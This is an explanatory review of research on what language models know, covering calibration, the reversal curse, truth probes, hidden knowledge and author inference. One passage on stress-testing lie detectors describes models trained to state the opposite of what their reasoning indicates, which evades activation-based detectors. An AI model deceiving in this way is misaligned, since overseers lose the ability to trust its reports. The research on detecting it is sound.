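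Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tested Anthropic base models with 800 million to 52 billion weights. The largest were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions when the prompt listed the options with letters. Without the list, the probability of a right answer would be spread over different wordings of it, such as "Washington" and "George Washington". Replacing one option with "none of the above" made both accuracy and calibration worse. In 2023, OpenAI reported in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* that the GPT-4 base model was highly calibrated on part of MMLU, a collection of four-option questions from 57 subjects, and that post-training made its calibration significantly worse.

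Newer work supports both findings. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, compared six base models with their post-trained versions on MMLU, counting the probabilities of all four options:

| Model | Base: accuracy | Base: calibration error | Post-trained: accuracy | Post-trained: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
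| Llama 3.1 8B | 63% | 0.07 | 69% | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74% | 0.06 | 79% | 0.11 |
| Qwen3 4B | 68% | 0.04 | 73% | 0.24 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81% | 0.04 | 83% | 0.14 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49% | 0.06 | 58% | 0.42 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73% | 0.10 | 74% | 0.25 |

The average error rose from 0.06 to 0.22. Most of the rise came from post-training and a small part from the chat format. The damage may be partly superficial, because Kadavath and colleagues largely repaired it in their own post-trained models by dividing all the scores by a constant before turning them into probabilities.

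Multiple choice is a special case because a single letter stands for the whole answer. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) drew 50 answers to each open question and grouped those that meant the same thing. If 35 of the 50 name Tereshkova in some form, the model's confidence in that answer is 70 percent. Across more than 650 evaluations, nearly all the base models that answered directly were well calibrated, including ones with under a billion weights. Many post-trained models were overconfident. Base models that wrote out their reasoning on maths problems were underconfident, because their most common answer was nearly always right but often had only a modest lead over the others.

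They explain the base models' good calibration by the training loss. Suppose a model is right on only 60 percent of the questions where its confidence is 70 percent. If we treat each answer as simply right or wrong, its average loss on those questions is 0.696, and lowering its confidence to 60 percent would cut the loss to 0.673. Training should find such an easy improvement, provided the network can tell from the question alone how its answers will be distributed. This explanation is a conjecture with partial proofs, but it correctly predicted which models and answer styles would be well calibrated.

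Good calibration doesn't show that a model knows the answers. A model that gives 25 percent to each option on every four-option question and gets a quarter of them right is perfectly calibrated, yet it knows none of the answers. Nakkiran and colleagues found no correlation between accuracy and calibration error in base models that answered directly. Calibration is also measured over a set of questions, so it can't show whether a model knows the fact about Tereshkova.

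It also doesn't carry over to what a base model writes about its own confidence. When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues had the six base models give a percentage for each possible answer, the errors ranged from 0.17 to 0.52. A phrase like "90 percent sure" in a completion is a prediction of what a writer would put there, and people are often overconfident.

### Asking in the other direction

Someone who can answer "Who was the first woman in space?" can normally also say what Valentina Tereshkova is known for. Berglund and colleagues found that language models do badly at this kind of reversal and called the failure the reversal curse.

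They invented 90 facts about fictitious celebrities. A third of them always appeared in training with the name first, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", and a third always had the description first. The remaining third appeared in both orders, in separate documents, so that the models could learn that such facts are reversible. The results for the largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion weights, were:

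| Order in training | Same order in the test | Opposite order in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Name first | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description first | 96.7% | 0.1% |

Exact descriptions are harder to reproduce than names, which partly explains the 50 percent. A model that scores zero could still have learned a weak link between a description and a name, so Berglund and colleagues also compared probabilities. After a description, the right name was no more likely than a random one in any of 12 fine-tuned models of four sizes. Smaller Llama-1 models from Meta failed in the same way.

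Some evidence also comes from real facts. When asked for a celebrity's parent, GPT-4, a post-trained model, answered correctly 79 percent of the time. When asked for a child of the parents it had named, it gave the celebrity only 33 percent of the time, even though one correct answer in ten tries counted as a success. It could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but not Tom Cruise as her son. Llama-1 base models showed the same gap, so post-training can't be the whole cause. Web pages about Tom Cruise mention his mother, but few pages are about her.

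The models can reverse a statement that is in the prompt. Berglund and colleagues gave GPT-3 the fact in one order and asked for it in the other, and nearly every model size scored 100 percent. That test is easy because the model can copy the answer from the prompt. Lampinen and colleagues put all the celebrity facts into the prompt of the post-trained Gemini model and still got nearly perfect scores, whereas fine-tuning on the same facts gave scores near zero. The problem therefore lies in how training stores a fact.

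A likely reason is that predicting "Hawthorne" after *Abyssal Melodies* and predicting *Abyssal Melodies* after "Hawthorne" are separate tasks, and training on text that puts the title first rewards only the first task. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proves a version of this for a simplified model. In that model, training fills in the block of weights from the first item to the second and leaves the block for the opposite direction at zero.

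If this account is right, training on both orders should help, and it does. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on each text both forwards and backwards, keeping names intact, and the models did much better on reversal. Berglund and colleagues had found that adding paraphrases in the same order made no difference. But Lampinen and colleagues got high scores by adding to the training data reversals and other inferences that a model had written with the facts in its prompt.

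These methods don't show that a network trained on a fact in one direction learns it in both. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) found that the base version of Gemma 3 4B still scored close to zero on reversals after ordinary next-token training. They then trained the post-trained version on sentences preceded by a copy with some words blanked out, so that it sometimes had to predict the name from the description. It reached 45 percent on the fictitious celebrities. When they never blanked out the name, the score fell to zero. In simple measurements of the network's internals, the two directions of a fact looked no more closely related than two different facts. A model that passes in both directions may therefore have stored two separate associations.

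Some reversal tests are unfair. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that swapping the two halves of a sentence doesn't always produce a statement that follows from the original. "Tereshkova was a Soviet cosmonaut" doesn't establish that her name should follow "The Soviet cosmonaut was". This objection doesn't apply to Berglund's invented celebrities, because each description fits only one person.

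Lampinen and colleagues also found a partial exception. Fine-tuning alone produced some correct reversals when the facts belonged to a larger system of categories and properties. They suggest that other facts in the system help. For example, a model that has learned "birds include eagles" may favour "eagles are a type of bird" because it has also learned that eagles have wings. The model would then be relying on a useful association rather than inferring the reversal from the original sentence.

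### Using the fact in another task

In real documents, a fact often matters without being the answer to a direct question. A newspaper might print "In 1983, Sally Ride became the first woman to travel to space" and then, further down the page, "Correction:". If a model continues this text by naming Valentina Tereshkova, it has used the fact that she was first to fix the error. This is better evidence that the model knows the fact than a correct answer to a quiz question, although the training data may contain corrections of this same mistake.

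A model may fail such a task for reasons unrelated to the fact. If it can't give the number of letters in the surname of the first woman in space, it may just have trouble counting letters, since its input is tokens rather than letters. Researchers need to check that it can do the same task with other names.

Berglund and colleagues tested one kind of transfer by fine-tuning Llama-1 models on instructions about how to answer particular questions, then asking the questions. The models gave the specified answer more than 80 percent of the time if the question came first in the instruction. If the instruction had the form "Answer with *Charlotte's Web* when you see" followed by the question, they did so less than 7 percent of the time. So the models could follow an instruction they had learned, but only if the question and answer had appeared in the same order in training as in the test.

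Lampinen and colleagues asked models for conclusions that followed from the trained facts, which overlaps with the problem of combining two facts without written steps. Fine-tuned models did better than chance on simple syllogisms, partly because familiar word associations sometimes lead to the valid conclusion. They did much better with the statements in the prompt. The hardest questions were about categories for which the training data gave only the larger category they belonged to. Even putting the data in the prompt barely helped with these questions.

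### Is an assertion evidence of belief?

When a person says that Tereshkova was the first woman in space, we normally assume they believe it. The philosopher G. E. Moore drew attention to this link in 1942 with sentences like "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is". Both halves could be true at once, but nobody could sensibly assert them together.

*Assertion and Belief* (Zheng, Cao and colleagues, October 2026) reported the first test of language models on Moore's paradox. It tested 12 models from the Qwen3.5, K2-Horizon, Gemma 4 and Claude families, all post-trained. The models read sentences that a character called Robin had sincerely said, such as "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that", and judged whether they made sense. Overall, the models accepted these sentences less often than ordinary ones and more often than contradictions, as people do. When Robin was only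 reading the first half aloud from a worksheet, acceptance rose by 40 percentage points, or 53 with reasoning switched on, but it rose much less for an ordinary sentence in the same setting.

Zheng and colleagues then checked whether the judgements came from reasoning about Robin. They asked each model what Robin would say in each of 12 situations, and separately which situations she might be in if she said the paradoxical sentence. The answers often conflicted. In some situations, a model's own earlier answers implied that Robin would never say the sentence. With reasoning on, the models still accepted 27 to 58 percent of these situations, depending on the model family. Their written reasoning mostly cited a rule about assertion, and the Qwen models and Claude Haiku 5.5 usually mentioned Moore by name. Written reasoning can misrepresent how a model reached its answer, but the conflicting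 answers also suggest that the models had learned a rule about odd sentences without applying it consistently to speakers.

The study concerns judgements about someone else's words, so it doesn't test whether a model believes what it asserts, and it includes no base models. A base model would probably give a low probability to "Tereshkova was the first woman in space, but I don't believe it", but that could be simply because such sentences are rare in ordinary text. The worksheet is a more useful comparison. When a base model continues a flat-earth pamphlet, its sentences are more like Robin's reading than her sincere statements, so they are poor evidence of what the model believes, if it believes anything.

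An assistant's answers are better candidates for assertions, but the confidence attached to them can behave oddly. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed post-trained models the same answer either as their own reply or as something the user had written. On average, the models rated the answer 16 points more likely to be true when it was presented as their own. *From Evidence to Belief* (Kim, Kim and Thorne, 2025) tested whether confidence responds to evidence as a belief should, using two older post-trained models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. Supporting evidence raised confidence in both. But when GPT-3.5 saw misleading solutions to school maths problems, its average stated confidence rose from 74 to 93 percent while its accuracy fell from 8 to 2 percent. GPT-4o became less confident, as it should.

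### What "the model knows that *p*" takes for granted

We expect a person who knows that Tereshkova was the first woman in space to recognise the question in any ordinary wording, to choose her over Savitskaya, and to notice when an article says it was Sally Ride. We can reasonably expect the same of a base model, as long as the tests use documents whose writers would get the fact right. A single completed sentence isn't enough to show that the model knows the fact. The model doesn't need to be well calibrated in general, because a person can know this fact and still be very overconfident about the rest of history.

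Reversal is less clear. People are slower at reciting the alphabet backwards, and many film fans who once read the name of Tom Cruise's mother would not recognise it on its own. But Berglund and colleagues know of no case of people failing as completely as the fine-tuned models did. Most listeners will assume that a model which "knows" who composed *Abyssal Melodies* can also say what Uriah Hawthorne composed. For a famous fact, this is usually true, because the training data has it in both orders. For an obscure one, it is better to test both orders, or to say only that the model can produce the name from the description.

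## Do a model's internal states hold knowledge that its answers leave out?

After "From the Moon, the Great Wall of China is", a base model may give "visible" the highest probability because most writers would use that word. Its layers might still represent the fact that nobody can see the wall from there. The next-token probabilities can't settle this, so researchers look at the model's activations, the lists of numbers that the layers compute for each token. They call a fact hidden knowledge if they can read it from the activations but the model's answers don't show it.

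### How a probe works

The usual tool is a probe, a small classifier that researchers train to read one piece of information from a model's activations. To build one for truth, they collect statements such as "Tripoli is a city in Libya" and "Rome is the name of a country" and label each one true or false. They run each statement through the language model, keeping its weights fixed, and give the probe only the last token's activations at one chosen layer. They use the last token because only its activations can reflect the whole statement, since the model processes each token without access to later ones.

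The simplest kind of probe is linear:

p = σ(w · h + b)

*h* is the saved list of numbers, *w* is a list of weights of the same length, and *b* is a single number. The probe multiplies the two lists entry by entry, adds up the results and adds *b*. The function σ turns the total into a probability, *p*. If *h* were only (2, −1), with *w* = (1.5, 0.5) and *b* = −0.5, the total would be 2 and *p* would be 0.88. Training adjusts *w* and *b* until true statements score near 1 and false ones near 0. Geometrically, *h* is a point in space and *w* is an arrow, and points further along the arrow score higher. If the same arrow separates true from false statements of many kinds, researchers call it a truth direction.

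A fair test uses new statements, preferably on a topic the probe wasn't trained on. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, ran this test on a LLaMA base model with 33 billion weights, following a method by Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell. Their probes, small nonlinear neural networks, labelled 69 to 88 percent of statements correctly on six unfamiliar topics, including animals, companies and chemical elements.

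To test whether probes learn the facts from their own training data, *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) replaced all the weights of the Llama 3.1 8B base model with random numbers. The paper measured the chance that a probe ranks a random true statement above a random false one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On statements about animals, four kinds of probe scored between 0.50 and 0.58 with the random weights and 1.0 with the real ones. The information the probes use therefore comes from pretraining, but it could be about something that usually accompanies truth rather than truth itself.

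### Searching without labels

Labels limit what a probe can find. People can't label statements they can't judge, and when they mislabel one, a probe scores better by copying the mistake. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) proposed contrast-consistent search, which needs no labels. It relies on the logical rule that a statement and its negation can't both be true or both be false.

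The method has four steps:

1. Turn each yes-or-no question into a pair of texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No".
2. Run both texts through the language model and save the activations for the last token.
3. Subtract the average of all the "Yes" activations from each "Yes" activation, and do the same for "No". This is meant to remove the obvious difference between the two texts, which is the word at the end.
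4. Train a linear probe to give each text a probability of being true, *p*⁺ for "Yes" and *p*⁻ for "No", with the lowest possible loss.

The loss for one question is

[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The left-hand term measures consistency and is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. On its own, it would allow the probe to output 0.5 for every input. The right-hand term measures confidence and is small only if at least one of the probabilities is close to zero.

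| *p*⁺ | *p*⁻ | Consistency term | Confidence term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 0 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |

The formula has no term for whether cats are mammals, so the method needs no labels. This is also why the last two rows have the same loss, although the answer is yes in one and no in the other. Burns and colleagues scored each probe with its answers as given and with them reversed, then kept the better result, so its accuracy could never fall below 50 percent.

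They tested the method on six models and ten sets of questions, which covered film reviews, news topics, reading comprehension and common sense. Without one model that had trained on most of the test sets, the method's average accuracy was 71.2 percent. Comparing the models' probabilities for the two answers gave 67.2 percent, after a correction for models that favoured one answer throughout. A probe trained with labels reached 83.7 percent. Only GPT-J was a base model of the kind that predicts the next token, and it scored lowest on all three measures, with 61.7, 56.0 and 78.1 percent respectively. The other five had different architectures, and most had extra training on question answering or a similar task.

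When Burns and colleagues put several wrongly answered questions before the real one, the accuracy of a question-answering model called UnifiedQA fell from 80.4 to 70.9 percent, while the accuracy of the probe reading its activations went from 82.1 to 83.8 percent. They report that correctly answered questions at the start had much the same effect, so the unusual format may have caused the drop. The result therefore doesn't show that the model went along with the wrong answers while its activations still encoded the right ones.

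### What else fits the loss

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the loss has no special connection to truth. For example, a probe could give *p*⁺ = 1 and *p*⁻ = 0 to every question with an even number of letters, and the reverse to every other question. The two probabilities would always add up to one and one of them would always be zero, so the loss would be zero. The same is true for any other yes-or-no property of a question. The proof shows only that such probes are possible. A linear probe may be unable to count letters, and training may favour truth for other reasons.

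Farquhar and colleagues also tested whether probes could tell positive film reviews from negative ones, mainly using Chinchilla, a base model with 70 billion weights. When they added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt, the probes' accuracy on the reviews fell to chance, and many of the probes separated the banana prompts from the shed prompts perfectly. In a more realistic version, they added a statement that someone called Alice thought the review was positive or negative, again chosen at random. The probes then matched Alice's opinion rather than the review. They caution that these probes may have detected only whether the word in Alice's opinion matched the word in the answer.

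Probes trained with labels still worked well in these experiments, so the model's internal states still held the information about the reviews. Contrast-consistent search had found something more prominent instead. Farquhar and colleagues expect more sophisticated methods to have the same problem, because a network that predicts internet text would benefit from representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe. Each of those sets of beliefs could be about as consistent as the truth.

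Levinstein and Herrmann found an even simpler failure with LLaMA. They paired plain statements with their negations, and the probes reached a very low loss but an accuracy of only 50 to 57 percent. At two of the three layers they tried, the probes' outputs averaged above 0.96 for statements without a negation and below 0.04 for statements with one. The probes had learned to detect the word "not", even though the subtraction in step 3 should have prevented this.

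Negation also defeated the probes with labels:

| Test statements | Trained on plain statements about other topics | Also trained on the plain versions of the test statements and on negations from another topic |
|---|---|---|
| Negated scientific facts | 37–41% | 53–60% |
| Negated statements about companies | 43–56% | 57–63% |

The probes were 81 to 83 percent accurate on the plain scientific facts, but did worse than a coin toss once the statements contained "not". A probe that had detected truth should not fail this way. These probes had probably found some property that correlates with truth in plain statements and with falsehood in negated ones.

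Levinstein and Herrmann also list properties that are much harder to rule out, such as being true and commonly believed, or being true and easy to check online. People can confidently label only fairly uncontroversial statements, and such properties nearly always coincide with truth in those statements.

### What later work on truth directions repaired

*The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) suggests that earlier probes may have detected how closely words are associated instead of whether a sentence is true. "Beijing" and "China" are closely associated, and a network may well represent that association. The association goes with truth in "Beijing is in China" but with falsehood in "Beijing is not in China", so training a probe on both kinds of sentence should stop it from relying on association.

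They tested this on three LLaMA-2 base models with 7, 13 and 70 billion weights, using short statements with clear answers. Training probes on statements together with their opposites did improve accuracy on other datasets. For the two larger models, probes trained only on number comparisons, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four" and the matching "smaller" sentences, correctly labelled more than 95 percent of Spanish translations as true or false. In one very simple method, they subtracted the average activation for false statements from the average for true ones and used the result as the truth direction.

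The study's comparison of truth with probability is its most useful part for base models. LLaMA-2-70B rated "France" the most likely country after "The city of Paris is not in". Across negated statements about Spanish translations, the correlation between truth and log probability was −0.89, so the model tended to assign higher probability to the false ones. Marks and Tegmark also trained probes to separate likely text from unlikely text, and these did worse than chance on such negated statements. The truth probes therefore can't have been measuring how probable each sentence was. This is a real but modest case of a base model's activations containing information that its predictions leave out. However, the activations came from the finished sentence, while the model had to predict "France" before the sentence was complete.

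Bao and colleagues think the earlier failures came more from weak language models than from bad probes. They trained probes on plain statements about six topics and tested them on the negations. With Llama 2 7B, the probes failed on all six topics. They beat chance on four topics with Llama 2 13B and Llama 3.1 8B, and on five with Llama 3.1 70B. The post-trained versions gave the same counts, except that the largest succeeded on all six topics. Post-training therefore contributed little to this ability. However, a probe can beat chance and still often be wrong, and success on four of six topics is weak evidence for a general representation of truth.

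A probe's accuracy also depends on the layer. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes at every layer of four post-trained models with 2 to 9 billion weights. In the 32-layer Llama 3.1 8B, probes at layers 4 to 10 were nearly perfect on sentences like "The city of Paris is in France" but got negated sentences almost exactly backwards. Probes at the middle layers did well on both. This can't fully explain what Levinstein and Herrmann found, because they probed layers 52 to 60 of a 60-layer network.

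Poulis and colleagues found that the probes often did poorly when the network had to work out whether a statement was true. One test sentence was "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund." Probes trained on lists of two cities scored only 0.57 on lists of five, where 0.5 is guessing. Probes trained on lists of five scored 0.82, so the activations contained relevant information, but in a different direction. Probes trained on one-step sums also did poorly on sums with two or three steps. Poulis and colleagues didn't check how well the models could answer these questions, so some of the failures may have occurred because the models miscounted. Either way, we can't assume that a truth direction that works for remembered facts also works for conclusions.

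Probes can also fail when a model plays a character. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) collected 8,916 responses from three models playing people with false beliefs, such as conspiracy theorists. Many of the eight existing probes they tested failed to flag the falsehoods, particularly when the true and false answers came from the same character. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) trained 13 reasoning models to say the opposite of what their written reasoning suggested they believed. Detectors based on activations or token probabilities did much worse on these models than on models simply prompted to lie. Cooney concludes that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes.

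The models in those two studies were following instructions, which base models do less reliably. But a base model is always predicting some writer's words, so a probe for it has the same problem with almost every document. If the document is a flat-earth pamphlet, the probe could be detecting whether the Earth is flat or whether this author would say so. A true-or-false probe also has to label statements as true or false when the network has no information about them. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2025) proposes a probe with more than two categories.

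### Present, used, or treated as true

People often go straight from a successful probe to the conclusion that the model believes something. That runs together three different claims about a statement such as "Chicago is in Canada":

- The activations contain information about whether it is true.
- The network uses that information to compute its output.
- The network treats the statement as true, or as false.

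A probe's accuracy supports only the claim that the information is present. Levinstein and Herrmann explain why with a story about an uncle whose stock tips are always wrong. His nephew makes excellent forecasts by reversing every tip. The forecasts depend entirely on what the uncle says, but they are the opposite of what he thinks. Likewise, a probe is trained to be accurate, and it may become accurate by combining signals in a way that the network never does.

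To find out whether a network uses some information, researchers have to change the information and see what happens to the output. Marks and Tegmark first looked for where the LLaMA-2 base models store information about whether a statement is true. They gave the models a prompt with two labelled examples, followed by "The city of Toronto is in Canada. This statement is:". They saved the activations, ran the same prompt with "Chicago" in place of "Toronto", and swapped in the saved activations one at a time. Some of the swaps that pushed the prediction towards "TRUE" were at the city's name, as expected. Others were at the last word of the statement and the full stop after it, where the network could have stored information about whether the whole statement was true.

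They then used prompts about Spanish translations and added the truth direction to the activations at those last positions. They measured the effect using the probability of "TRUE" minus the probability of "FALSE". Suppose this difference averages 0.6 for true statements and −0.6 for false ones, and adding the truth direction raises the average for false statements to 0.42. The change is 1.02 out of a possible 1.2, which gives an effect of 0.85. An effect of 1 would mean the model labels false statements "TRUE" as confidently as it labels true ones.

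| Source of the direction | LLaMA-2-13B: false to true | LLaMA-2-13B: true to false | LLaMA-2-70B: false to true | LLaMA-2-70B: true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City statements and their negations, difference of averages | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| The same statements, ordinary trained linear probe | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Likely and unlikely text, difference of averages | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

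The directions in the top row came from sentences about cities but changed the labels on statements about Spanish vocabulary, which is good evidence that these base models use a fairly general signal. In the 13-billion-weight model, the ordinary probe classified the Spanish statements about as accurately but had much less effect, so a probe's accuracy is a poor guide to what a network uses. The bottom row is a problem for this account because the direction for likely text also had a large effect, especially from false to true, although it didn't reliably distinguish true statements from false ones. This may be because truth and probability have a correlation of 0.95 in plain Spanish translations. An intervention on negated sentences, where truth and probability diverge, would be a better test.

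These experiments don't show that the network treats the altered statement as true. The network only has to produce a label, and it could use a signal for that without using it for anything else. If the intervention made the network treat "Chicago is in Canada" as true, it should also make the network more likely to predict that people in Chicago pay in Canadian dollars. Marks and Tegmark also accept that their statements can't separate truth from common belief.

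### Hidden knowledge as better ranking

A probe that sorts statements into true and false may also succeed without much knowledge of any one fact. A model can contain enough information to reject "Stellantis" as the maker of a bus without containing the name of the company that made it. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, therefore define knowledge of a fact by how well a model ranks the possible answers to a single question. They pair every correct answer with every plausible wrong one and calculate

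K = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all pairs).

The score is external if it comes from the model's token probabilities and internal if it comes from the model's activations. A model has hidden knowledge if an internal score gives a clearly higher average K than every external score.

Their example is the question "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. These are the scores for the post-trained model Gemma 2 9B:

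| Answer | Correct? | Probability of writing it | Probability of "True" when asked to check it | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| **K** | | **3/8** | **5/8** | **8/8** |

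Pairing each of the two correct answers with each of the four wrong ones makes eight pairs. Ranking the answers by the model's probability of writing them gets three pairs right, because "Volvo" ranks above every wrong answer except "BMW" and "Volvo Buses" ranks last. Having the model check each answer gets five right, because "Volvo Buses" scores above three wrong answers and ties with "BMW Group", while "Volvo" scores above two. The probe gets all eight right, but it gives every answer a probability below 0.5, so using it as a true-or-false classifier would reject all six answers and lose the information in their ranking.

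Gekhman and colleagues ran the full test on post-trained versions of Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B. They used about 1,700 questions on who someone married, who made a product, which label released a record and who wrote a book. For each question, they drew 1,000 answers from the model, had another language model grade them, and added the correct answer if it was missing. They trained the linear probe on separate questions, mostly ones the model could answer.

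The probe gave a higher K than any of three external scores for every model and every type of question. The average relative gap was 40 percent, equivalent to a rise from 0.50 to 0.70, and ranged from 14 percent for Llama to 57 percent for Gemma. The best external score always came from asking the model to check each answer, so a different question could draw out some of the knowledge missing from the models' first answers. In 9 percent of cases, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model had not produced the correct answer once in 1,000 attempts.

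In practice, the gain was small. The models' ordinary answers were right 21.2 percent of the time on average, and using the probe to choose among the 1,000 answers raised this to 23.7 percent. When the researchers also added the correct answer in cases where the model had never produced it, accuracy reached 32.0 percent.

The comparison somewhat favours the probe, because it was trained to recognise correct answers and the external scores were not. The definition also requires an internal score that beats every possible external one, and the comparison included only three. A classifier trained to combine the token probabilities might close part of the gap. In terms of the three claims, the probe shows that information about the right company was present in Gemma's activations. It gives no evidence that Gemma used this information, and Gemma's strong tendency to answer "BMW" suggests that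 it mostly didn't when answering.

The size of the gap in base models is an open question. Post-training can distort token probabilities, as the calibration results suggest, and this may cause some of the gap, so the gap may be smaller in base models. But it could well be larger for popular errors, which base models tend to reproduce.

### Beliefs inferred from behaviour

Researchers can also look for a hidden belief without examining a model's internal states. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (September 2026), Smolin and Wilder asked whether a single number could account for what a model says and does about an uncertain event. The model judged 500 cases in each of three areas: whether a patient had chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf was secretly the werewolf, and which version of a social science experiment would produce the higher result.

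For each case, they put 16 separate questions to the model. Three asked how likely the event was, as a number or on a scale. The other 13 asked for a decision, such as whether to test the patient. Some of these came with a rule, which could be a minimum probability for acting, the costs of two kinds of mistake, or the terms of a bet. Smolin and Wilder then estimated the number *z*, between 0 and 1, that best fitted the answers they had and used it to predict answers they had held back. For decisions with a threshold τ, one version of their formula is

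logit P(act) = α + β[logit(z) − logit(τ)],

where logit(*x*) is the logarithm of *x*/(1 − *x*). The constant α allows for a general tendency to act, and β says how sharply decisions depend on the belief. With invented values of α = 0, β = 2 and *z* = 0.3, the model would order the kidney test 75 percent of the time if told to act above 20 percent, and 42 percent of the time if told to act above a third. Because β is positive, a stronger belief must always make action more likely. Without some restriction of this kind, a single number could encode any pattern of behaviour at all.

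The most capable of the nine models, such as GPT-5.6 Terra, fitted this account well. When Smolin and Wilder used *z* to rank cases by a held-back answer, they put between 80 and 95 percent of pairs in the right order. Predictions for these models stayed accurate when the formula was fitted only to other areas and other kinds of rule. For the best models, the stated probability alone had over 90 percent of the predictive power of all the other answers combined. Weaker models such as Gemma 3 4B were much less predictable, and their decisions changed more when the same choice was presented as a bet.

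All nine models were post-trained. Smolin and Wilder use the term "base model" to mean the weights that every conversation with a model shares. To test how far a belief belongs to those weights, they had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 write several pieces of reasoning about the same case, then asked for a probability several times after each. About half of the variation in the answers depended on which piece of reasoning came before, so the belief came partly from text the model had just written.

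The study supports the claim that strong post-trained models act on something like a degree of belief when making decisions about a single yes-or-no question. It can't reveal hidden knowledge, because *z* comes entirely from the models' answers, and a model with a consistent but false belief would fit the formula just as well. With a base model, the 16 questions would have to become 16 documents, and different implied writers could reasonably give different answers. A low score could then mean either that the network had no stable estimate or that it was predicting several people who disagreed.

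## What can a base model infer about the author and setting of a text?

Clues about a text's date, place and genre can lower a base model's loss, just as clues about the writer's profession can in the note that mentions "dyspnea". For example, "carriage" is a better guess after "We drove to town in the" in a letter from 1850 than in one from 1950.

In *A Stylometric Application of Large Language Models*, Stropkay, Chen and colleagues (2025) showed that the author alone makes a measurable difference to how well a model predicts a text. They trained a separate GPT-2 model, an early OpenAI design, from scratch on the works of each of eight authors. Each model predicted unseen text by its own author better than text by the others. A single model trained on all eight could therefore lower its loss by using clues about who wrote a given page.

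### How clues add up

Bayes' rule gives the best estimate that a set of clues allows. Suppose that one member of a forum writes 1 percent of its comments, and that the wording of a new comment is 1,000 times as likely if she wrote it as if somebody else did. The 1 percent is the prior probability and the 1,000 is the likelihood ratio. The calculation is simplest with odds:

odds that she wrote it = (0.01 / 0.99) × 1,000 ≈ 10.1

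probability = 10.1 / (1 + 10.1) ≈ 0.91

So the probability that she wrote the comment is about 91 percent. If she wrote only one comment in a million, the same clues would give a probability of 0.1 percent.

Each clue can be weak. If ten independent clues are each twice as likely in her comments as in other people's, their combined likelihood ratio is 1,024 to 1. But real clues overlap. Someone who writes about AI will use many AI terms, so ten of those terms are much weaker evidence than ten unrelated habits.

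Logarithms turn the multiplication into a sum. In the example, the log of the prior odds is −4.60 and the log of the likelihood ratio is 6.91. Their sum is 2.31, so the posterior odds are *e* to the power of 2.31, or about 10.1. Networks are well suited to this calculation because their layers add up weighted numbers and softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities. If training gives each clue roughly the right weight, a single forward pass can produce the Bayesian answer without comparing the candidates one by one.

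### Naming the author of a forum comment

The best-known test of this on a base model comes from janus, a pseudonymous researcher with access to the GPT-4 base model. Janus took two comments from one page of the forum LessWrong, added "- comment by" after each and looked at the probabilities for the next token. One comment was by gwern, a pseudonymous essayist, and the other by the AI safety researcher Beth Barnes. The model gave about 92 percent to gwern for his comment, counting different spellings, and about 6 percent to "Beth" for hers, behind "adam", "ev" and "Daniel". Janus also tried davinci-002, a weaker base model:

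| Next token | GPT-4 base, gwern's comment | GPT-4 base, Barnes's comment | davinci-002, gwern's comment | davinci-002, Barnes's comment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "gw" | 84.6% | 2.4% | 1.3% | 0.3% |
| "Beth" | 0.005% | 5.9% | 0.003% | 0.01% |

Both models gave each name a higher probability after its owner's comment, and the difference was much larger in the stronger model. "Beth" had a probability of only 6 percent after Barnes's comment, but that is about 1,100 times its probability after gwern's comment. That ratio is inflated because gwern's name had 92 percent of the probability after his own comment, which left little for other names. If we exclude his name from both cases, "Beth" was about 90 times as likely after Barnes's comment, which is still a strong signal.

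Base rates helped the model identify gwern. He had written more than 11,000 comments on the forum, and people who use base models have noticed that his name comes up easily in discussions of language models. Even for Barnes's comment, the model put the probability that gwern was the author at 2.4 percent.

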